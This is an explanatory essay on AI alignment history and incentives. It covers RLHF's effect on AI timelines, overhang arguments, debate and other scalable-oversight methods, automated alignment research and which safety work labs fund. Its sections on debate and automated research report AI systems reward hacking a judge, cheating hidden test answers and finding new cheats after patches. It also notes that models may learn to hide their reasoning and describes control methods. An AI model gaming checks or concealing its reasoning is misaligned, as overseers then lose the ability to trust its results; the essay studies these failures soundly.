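| 5 years | 4 | 36.4 |

Christiano thought the extra investment would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that powerful AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards building general AI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

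The $10 billion that started the dispute therefore affects the estimate least. Going from 2 to 5 per cent multiplies the estimate by two and a half, while the table's range of effectiveness multiplies it by eight and its range of durations by seventeen. Duration depends on how soon something else would have attracted investors' attention, which is again a question of replaceability. If GPT-4 would have done so a few months later, ChatGPT brought powerful AI closer by days.

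The estimate also depends on the total used. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion. The same $10 billion is 20 per cent of that, which gives about ten weeks for a single year with no special multiplier. Counting only the money spent on frontier models changes the estimate in much the same way as treating that money as more effective.

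All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less, so RLHF's contribution could be anything from a few days to a few months. The figures also leave out Habryka's biggest worry besides the timing, that Microsoft and Google had joined the race. He considered them less careful than the labs already in it and expected their involvement to make regulation harder. A commenter replied that giant companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

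### Ngo's case against three labs

*What just happened?* focuses more on how people reasoned than on how many weeks any speedup amounted to. Ngo argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic kept finding reasons why work that advanced AI would also help alignment, and that hardly anybody challenged colleagues who used such reasons badly. He calls this culture "pragmatic alignment".

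At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued that alignment research needed language models strong enough to discuss human values with people. He led the effort to scale up GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 10,000 chips. As Ngo understands it, Geoffrey Irving supported building larger models for this purpose, and Christiano opposed it inside the company. At DeepMind, some people argued that language models were a safer route to general AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it would be good to speed up work on language models. Ngo's example from Anthropic is the assistant that researchers built to have something to align.

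Ngo doubts that the DeepMind argument was sincere, because anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to apply it to language models. This inference is weaker than he suggests, since RLHF makes only small changes to a model that has already learned from human writing. Someone could accept using RLHF this way and still fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world.

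Ngo argues that people who keep bringing about the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power. He includes himself among them, and says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, which he says would take a kind of reasoning about large-scale consequences that he can't do reliably.

Ngo has also softened his criticism in response to readers. The essay accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. Ngo withdrew the accusation after readers produced evidence that the paper's publication had been delayed for about six months. Another reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the labs, had welcomed OpenAI's paper on summaries because it measured how far one could push a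 reward model before it failed. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that slowing down can backfire by creating an overhang, which is unused potential for progress that could later be realised suddenly. If researchers had avoided RLHF, he wrote, people would have kept underestimating language models, and would then have rushed in when they discovered their mistake. He would rather see AI transform the world when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because a company that already spends $10 billion can't easily spend ten times as much. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen late, when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so he valued slow progress at that stage more than slow progress earlier.

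Suppose, for example, that AI goes from harmless to dangerous as the computing power used in training grows sixteenfold, or four doublings, and that the world's supply of chips doubles every year. If labs already use every chip they can buy, this transition takes four years. If they have held back and use only a sixteenth of the available chips, it could take perhaps one year once somebody decides to pay for it. Holding back delays the start of the transition but leaves less time to study it.

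Ngo objects that this works only if some other input still limits progress. Safety researchers have argued for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would be the limit. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Chip supply was the most plausible limit, but enthusiasm for AI has also drawn money into chips and data centres. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. If early excitement makes the chip supply in the example double every six months, the dangerous stretch lasts two years instead of four and still begins sooner.

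Companies can also use the argument when it suits them. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help reduce a chip overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the overhang larger, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead never have thought the argument through, but it didn't restrain him in either case.

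The other difficulty is that AI systems may improve very quickly on existing chips if they take over AI research. Ngo thinks this possibility defeats the overhang argument. One commenter replied that he had misread the argument, which concerns how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level, regardless of when that happens. The commenter argued that even a software-driven burst of progress would be slower with fewer chips, so it is better for it to happen early. Another answered that the burst now seemed likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip spending, which would be about the worst possible timing. The first commenter had already admitted that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument if they attracted more investment in hardware.

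The overhang argument is coherent, but it depends on the supply of chips not responding to excitement about AI, and the supply has responded. Christiano has also become more pessimistic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that shortages of computing power might not prevent a very fast acceleration once AI can do all AI research, and that six months could then bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. If he is right, the late stage when he expected most safety work to be done could be very short.

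### Credit for holding back

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to *What just happened?* that researchers who agree with Ngo and keep a useful idea private get almost no credit for it. In early 2023 his group discussed how language models would benefit from somewhere to write down their thoughts and from better software around them. It published nothing about this because the ideas seemed likely to advance capabilities. The group then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit thinks the group might have grown and become better known if it had pursued such ideas.

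He also noticed that one of Ngo's examples of integrity was awkward. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and publicly warned about the risks, but people listen to him partly because he used to work there, and someone with the foresight never to join would not have had that audience.

One reader suggested that researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea and reveal the idea once somebody else had found it. Another had considered this but decided against it, because a bare idea proves little, and showing that it was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments for something the researcher doesn't intend to use.

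Withholding findings may not achieve much either. Ngo praises the pseudonymous researcher Janus for not publicising chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, more than a year before the technique became common. A commenter who had urged EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, to show the same restraint now doubts that restraint made any difference.

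Kulveit's point helps explain how absorption can happen without anybody changing their mind. Funders and colleagues can see the methods that labs adopt but not the ones that researchers keep back. People who produce useful methods gain money, staff and influence, so the field gradually fills with work that labs can use.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied as someone whose work Ngo was criticising. He said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had simply assumed that they had. He argued that researchers need to try the simple method first. If they got good results by having AI systems debate each other, they would need RLHF as a comparison to tell whether the debate had helped or the human judgments alone explained the results. He also thought AI could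 easily have turned out worse. Equally capable systems might have done more damage, or been useless for tasks whose results are hard to check.

Marks conceded that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Ngo replied that nobody could reliably judge how things would have gone otherwise, and that most of what had gone well was luck.

Marks also mentioned that he publishes less of his work than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable. He would have to argue for publication with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. Absorption can thus make a safety method valuable enough that its owner has a reason not to share it, a drawback that estimates of acceleration leave out.

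### When the someone else reasons the same way

The argument that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway weakens the credit for it as much as the blame. If another team would have built it a year later, Christiano and his colleagues are responsible for only a year's worth of any harm, but they also gave safety research only a year's head start. One commenter in 2023 concluded that the work must then have been neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, as it does in most of science. He is right, but doing harmful things sooner matters too. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, credited him with "foundational work" on RLHF when it appointed him to its board, although he has said that others would have developed it without him.

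The argument also suggests that safety researchers should choose problems that nobody will pay to solve, because an extra researcher is hardest to replace there. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that companies already have a reason to fix the faults that customers notice, so a safety researcher who fixes one early mostly saves the company some time. Christiano's best answer is that RLHF was a necessary step towards the harder problems that companies won't pay to solve, but he admits that the follow-up work needed much larger models than he had expected, so waiting would have done less harm than he thought.

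The excuse that someone else would have launched a chatbot anyway fails when that someone else is making the same excuse. According to Ngo, the main rivals who might have launched one if OpenAI had not were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment, and they also told themselves that somebody else would do it. In a hypothetical case with three such teams, if any one of them holds back, another launches two months later, so each can truthfully say that its restraint would delay the launch by only two months. But if the next team, which has no interest in alignment, is two years behind, then all three holding back would delay the launch by two years. The three teams' separate estimates add up to only six months, which leaves eighteen months of the delay uncounted.

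The real gap may have been shorter. Google already had LaMDA in early 2022, and Christiano pointed out that researchers with no connection to alignment had invented both the Transformer and the kind of training behind GPT. One of Ngo's readers thought that the whole AI safety community had brought progress forward by at most 24 to 48 months. Christiano's guess that his own work made a difference of a few days is compatible with that ceiling, because his guess covers only one researcher.

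Ngo therefore recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group. But the rule doesn't clearly favour staying away from the labs. Another reader applied it and reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, only people without that fear will. Christiano has returned to OpenAI as a director and sits on the committee that oversees safety. Ngo objected in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity. He also gave up his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre where he thinks Christiano's outlook is the biggest influence.

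## From supervising stronger models to training them with AI feedback

Christiano defended RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, and the strength of that defence depends on what followed. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for the next step.

### Three proposals from 2018

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats with the improved model as the assistant. Suppose a person spends ten minutes on each question and always asks five subquestions. The model first learns to match one person working for ten minutes. In the next round it learns to match a person with five such assistants, or six ten-minute efforts. The round after that is equivalent to 31 efforts, and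 the next to 156, or 26 hours of human work.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tried this on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment didn't test whether people can break up messy real questions. In *What just happened?*, Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky's objection that the proposal hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact.

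In debate, two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks one winner, the system that said the most useful true things. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Their mathematical argument treats the judge as a simple algorithm that can do only a modest amount of checking. If one system presents an answer with its evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. If two systems argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

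For example, suppose Alice says there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob picks that half. After ten such steps a single number remains, and the judge can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the primes. Many real disputes don't divide so neatly, and Irving and colleagues call the mathematics an analogy. In their one experiment, two systems took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a judge who saw only six of them, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

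*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A person trains a first model with ordinary human feedback, and that model then helps the person evaluate the next one, which works on harder tasks. To help evaluate a system that writes scientific reports, for example, one assistant might check the sources and another might redo the calculations. The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues also wanted alignment to be "economical", with no penalty in cost or performance, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned systems. Like the developers of RLHF, they were aiming for a symbiotic innovation.

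When Christiano and Amodei announced the work on amplification, they wrote that OpenAI had explored amplification, debate and human feedback only "in a preliminary way" and was now scaling them up. It scaled up human feedback first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) suggests that amplification and debate might be harder to adopt because they assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while labs can add RLHF to a model that already has most of its abilities.

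### Constitutional AI

Labs did adopt AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace or supplement people's. Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and later used it for Claude. The paper's constitution was a list of about ten principles in plain English.

Anthropic began with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, Anthropic gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. Anthropic asked the model to say what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite it. The model replied that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its new answer advised against it. The model repeated the critique and rewriting several times, using principles drawn at random. Anthropic then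 trained a fresh copy of the language model to imitate the final versions.

The second stage was RLHF, except that a model, instead of people, compared the answers to harmful prompts. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the judging model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that quoted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

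Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that Anthropic had trained on human judgments of harm. It was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness, and it was less evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to dodge awkward questions because crowdworkers had rewarded it for doing so, while the new one explained its objections. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, since Anthropic now told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

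With AI feedback, Anthropic no longer needed people to label answers for harm. Bai and colleagues list this saving among their motives, along with safety. A lab that changes its mind about how its assistant should behave can edit a sentence in the written principles and rerun the process instead of hiring people to relabel everything. The method was cheaper and faster than the one it replaced and gave a better product, so a company had reason to want it even if it cared little about alignment.

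Using written principles also had an advantage for oversight, because people can read ten principles and object to one, whereas they can't work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels by reading them. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They also warn that AI supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and that it will work for stronger systems only if the supervisor stays capable enough and aligned.

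The three proposals of 2018 were meant to help people judge what they otherwise couldn't, whereas Constitutional AI took people out of judgments they could already make, such as what is wrong with hacking a neighbour's wifi. Ngo similarly complains that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI instead of designing principled ways for people to verify what AI does. He thinks Anthropic now relies on AI help too haphazardly to know whether its models are deceiving it.

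### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Another line of work kept human judges but had them evaluate smaller pieces of a model's output. Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. When a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, outcome supervision reinforces the bad reasoning too.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school word problems. Rewarding outcomes produced about as many correct final answers as rewarding steps, and needed fewer human labels. Rewarding steps, or using a reward model that imitated such feedback, made the reasoning much more reliable. The best methods cut the share of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8 per cent to 12.7 per cent. Among solutions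 with a correct final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

OpenAI found a larger benefit on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels marking individual solution steps as good, bad or neutral. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95 per cent each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 10 per cent reduces the score to 0.06. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, and the reward model picked one. Its choice was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. OpenAI did not train the language model on the scores, so the experiment tested only how well the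 reward models could choose between solutions.

Lightman and colleagues, who included Leike and Schulman, also argued that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding outcomes, because it encourages a model to reason in ways that people have approved rather than leaving it free to find any method that scores well. Because the safer method also performed better, they said it had a negative alignment tax.

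Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, two of the paper's authors, later worked on the reasoning model o1, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show whether it rewarded individual steps. DeepSeek tried rewarding steps while developing R1 but gave up because it found that steps were hard to define and check, and that using a trained model to judge them encouraged reward hacking. Some labs now avoid rewarding what a model writes in its reasoning, because doing so can teach the model to hide what it is doing. Step-by-step reasoning became central to frontier models, but R1, the best-documented early example, learned it mainly from rewards for outcomes, which Lightman and colleagues thought less safe than rewards for steps.

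### Debate, eight years on

Ngo writes that other methods were supposed to follow RLHF, but that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." As late as 2026, Anthropic said that researchers had discussed scalable oversight mostly in theoretical terms.

Experiments on debate gave mixed results for years. Short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about long stories. Later studies found that debate helped if the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but was much less reliable when they had no such advantage. Nearly all of this work tested debate as a way to help a judge decide, although the 2018 proposal was to use it to train AI systems.

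Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One model solved a competition mathematics problem as Alice, then criticised the solution as Bob. A weaker model, the judge, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the same judge but without Bob. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

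Without Bob, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start, and accuracy peaked and stayed there. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because on a task without known answers a lab can't see when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

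But the method worked only after some adjustment. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his criticisms grew longer, and he won almost every time because length swayed the judge. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words, which can also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. This happened in a study by Wells and colleagues at about the same time, where training made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

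The choice of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a false belief about them. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, didn't help. The gain from debate is encouraging, though random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3 per cent.

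AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. In groups of identical AI judges, minorities that started with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. This is awkward for the labs, because training takes millions of judgments and they will want AI to make most of them.

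*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the supervisor and the system it supervised, but all four succeeded less often as the gap widened.

Ngo's claim fairly described the years in which chatbots became products, but it is now too strong as a description of the research. A frontier lab has trained a capable model by debate and shown that this reduces a failure alignment researchers had predicted. There is still no evidence that any lab trains its commercial models this way, or that the method works on questions where nobody can check the answer afterwards.

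If labs do adopt it, they may do so for the same reasons they adopted RLHF. A judge that is harder to fool lets a lab train for longer on tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as open-ended research. Ngo expects grading such tasks to be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. He predicts that most work on grading them will be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to oversee much stronger ones.

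### Having AI do the alignment research

Some alignment researchers hope to hand much of the remaining problem over to AI systems. Jan Leike, who moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, has argued for years that AI should do alignment research. In the usual version of the plan, people first make sure that one generation of AI is trustworthy. That generation then helps them align the next, only slightly more capable one, and so on.

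*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, argues for automating alignment research because the field has more promising ideas than researchers to test them. A lab could run thousands of automated researchers at once, and if they took over the well-defined problems, people could spend their time on the vague and risky ones.

They tested this on a problem that resembles scalable oversight, training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments to learn from. They measured success by the share of the gap that a method closes:

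gap recovered = (new accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong one would score 80 with correct labels. A new method that gets the strong model to 75 has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

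The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming. However, when the researchers tried another top idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, it made no clear difference. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not foreseen. For example, they worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. After the researchers patched the system, the agents found new ways to cheat.

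A later project from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the agents' methods worked on all ten, even on tests the agents had never seen. The agents also beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' top method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The models were also small. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that nobody has tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

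In both projects the agents had a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and its authors include Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. People are bad at this, and AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. This could happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

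They worry especially about combining evidence. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it one time in 3,125. If they share a blind spot because copies of the same AI designed them, the chance could still be one in five. In that case, a safety report that assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of 625, even if it described each test accurately. Bowkis and colleagues think debate, in its present form, has no good solution to this either.

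In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI on one such matter of judgment. They asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs where the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. People agreed with the recorded preference about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent, and several other leading models did about as well as guessing.

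### Which research speeds up most

The most common objection to the plan is that a good automated alignment researcher is also a good automated AI researcher. Ngo says that if labs had been automating alignment research a few years ago, the automated researchers could easily have invented reasoning models. Both kinds of research require skill at reading papers, designing experiments, training models and interpreting results.

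Models are improving at these skills very quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they choose experiments. A model or a human expert decided what to try on one of eight research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. A model's multiplier is the chip time the best human expert needed to reach a score, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

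Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every fourteen months before then. The quality of the final results, ignoring the time taken, improved more slowly and did not accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a genuinely new component, though the human experts produced none either.

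The tasks ranged from choosing training data to making models resist malicious prompts, so the benchmark covers both capabilities and alignment. But every task had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Together with the TASTE results, this suggests that automation will help capabilities research more than alignment research. A lab can usually measure directly whether a new model is more capable, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, but it has only indirect evidence of whether the model is aligned.

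Supporters of the plan reply that labs will automate AI research anyway, and that safety research will fall behind if it still depends on people. Baig and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring how well AI can judge safety research. This is a good argument for using whatever agents exist, but a weaker one for making agents better at research in general. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Wen and colleagues, for instance, suggest that the logs of their automated researchers would be useful for training future ones.

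The effect on safety therefore depends on how a lab uses the agents. It could assign them mostly to alignment, but the same agents and chips could instead be improving its next model. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, a lab also deploys each new model only if there is good enough evidence that it is safe. A lab that followed this rule would sometimes have to delay deployment, even while its agents were making rapid progress on everything else.

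## Which safety research the labs fund, and what its benchmarks measure

Automated researchers work on whatever a lab assigns them, and human researchers mostly do too. A lab has commercial reasons to pay for some kinds of safety research but not for others.

### What a safety method earns and what it costs

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what a company can gain from safety research. A method may make the product more useful, as RLHF did. It may protect the company's reputation, which Microsoft's suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Or it may help the company comply with regulations such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of some models.

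A reputation for safety can also bring in customers. According to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claims about Constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated. They also quote a critic, Dai, who wrote in 2025 that "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise".

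The alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a lab loses by using a safety method. OpenAI's researchers used the term for the drop in test scores that RLHF caused, but the tax can also take the form of slower training or a later release. A company will readily accept a small tax if the method also helps sell its product. It needs some other motive to accept a large one, or to run a test that might stop a launch.

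Researchers who want labs to use their methods therefore try to keep the tax low. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. Labs mostly work on a model's behaviour at the end of training, after the model has learned from a lot of writing about AI, some of it about AI that deceives people or seizes power. Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from such writing how an AI is expected to behave.

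Researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. For one version, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then tested the models with questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

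The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9 per cent of the time. The documents dealt with the same situations as these questions, so a fairer test is a separate set of 1,503 questions for which the researchers wrote no documents. On those, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Removing most of the text about AI helped less, with rates of 31 per cent on the original questions and 22 per cent on the separate set.

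Much of the benefit survived the usual later training. When the researchers also told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained with the added documents. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. A lab wouldn't have to start from scratch, because adding them only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

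Tice and colleagues call this tax minimal, but a company that advertises its lead on such benchmarks might not. The models were also small, and choosing the right option on a written test is weaker evidence than behaving well in real work.

Tice and colleagues also found that the later training made their best-behaved model slightly worse. They blame the public safety data they used, which deals mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the documents they had added were about deception and power-seeking. This result bears on incentives because toxic content and dangerous requests are the problems that companies face in their products today.

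### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which safety research companies would do anyway, so that governments and charities could fund the rest. They looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the topic that fitted it best.

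| Topic | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | RLHF and ways to judge harder work | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what a network's internal numbers represent | 19 |
| Robustness | Good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain resources or influence | 3 |
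| Honesty | Getting models to report accurately what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Alternatives to today's methods that offer stronger guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Building simple models with a known fault in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Control | Preventing harm even from a misaligned model | 0 |

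The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Three of them have an obvious commercial use: human feedback makes chatbots helpful, robustness lets companies sell AI for riskier jobs, and evaluations reassure regulators and customers. Even within the largest topic, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods with near-term benefits, like RLHF, over speculative ones like debate. Google DeepMind's recent work on training models by debate is an exception.

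Interpretability fits the pattern less well. It might eventually help engineers design better models, but the benefit is indirect and most customers never notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it helps companies recruit, or that its place in the table reflects the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of these papers. If the second explanation is right, a lab's leaders can move a good deal of research towards work the market doesn't reward.

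The study predicted that companies would continue to neglect three topics:

- Model organisms. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage regulation. It also creates a record that it knew about the danger, which could count against it in court after an accident. Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work anyway, and Delaney and colleagues thought they might continue.
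- Multi-agent safety. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market for a short time.
- Safety by design. Replacing deep learning with something that engineers can prove safe would take many years, and the first results would probably be less capable than existing systems.

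They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. In one control method, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden vulnerabilities. Such methods don't improve the product, but a company that wants to use a model it doesn't fully trust has a reason to fund them.

A count of papers measures effort only roughly. Companies keep some safety research private, especially on robustness, where publication could help attackers. The study's first version missed some papers because of an error in its code, and the corrected version still left out relevant DeepMind work, partly because the search relied on words in the titles. Under Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024), which discusses the study, one commenter looked through the data for the field he knew and assumed that all the data was fairly noisy. Another thought that research outside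 the labs had probably done more for safety in total.

Later counts have similar weaknesses. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that the share of safety research in Anthropic's own posts was falling. But it counted a short note and a year's work as one post each, and Anthropic may have published some of its safety work elsewhere. At the three main machine learning conferences, where universities publish alongside companies, interpretability and training for alignment are also the most common safety topics, while control and model organisms are among the least common. Company incentives therefore can't be the only reason that researchers neglect those two.

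### What a delay costs

These counts leave out decisions about releases, where a safety method can cost far more than a research team's salaries. If a lab takes in $10 billion a quarter and a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, a safety test that delays the model by four weeks would cost about $300 million in sales.

The lab would also worry about losing customers to a competitor in the meantime. If it had signed long contracts for computing power assuming that sales would keep growing, it would find it even harder to wait, whatever its founders thought about safety.

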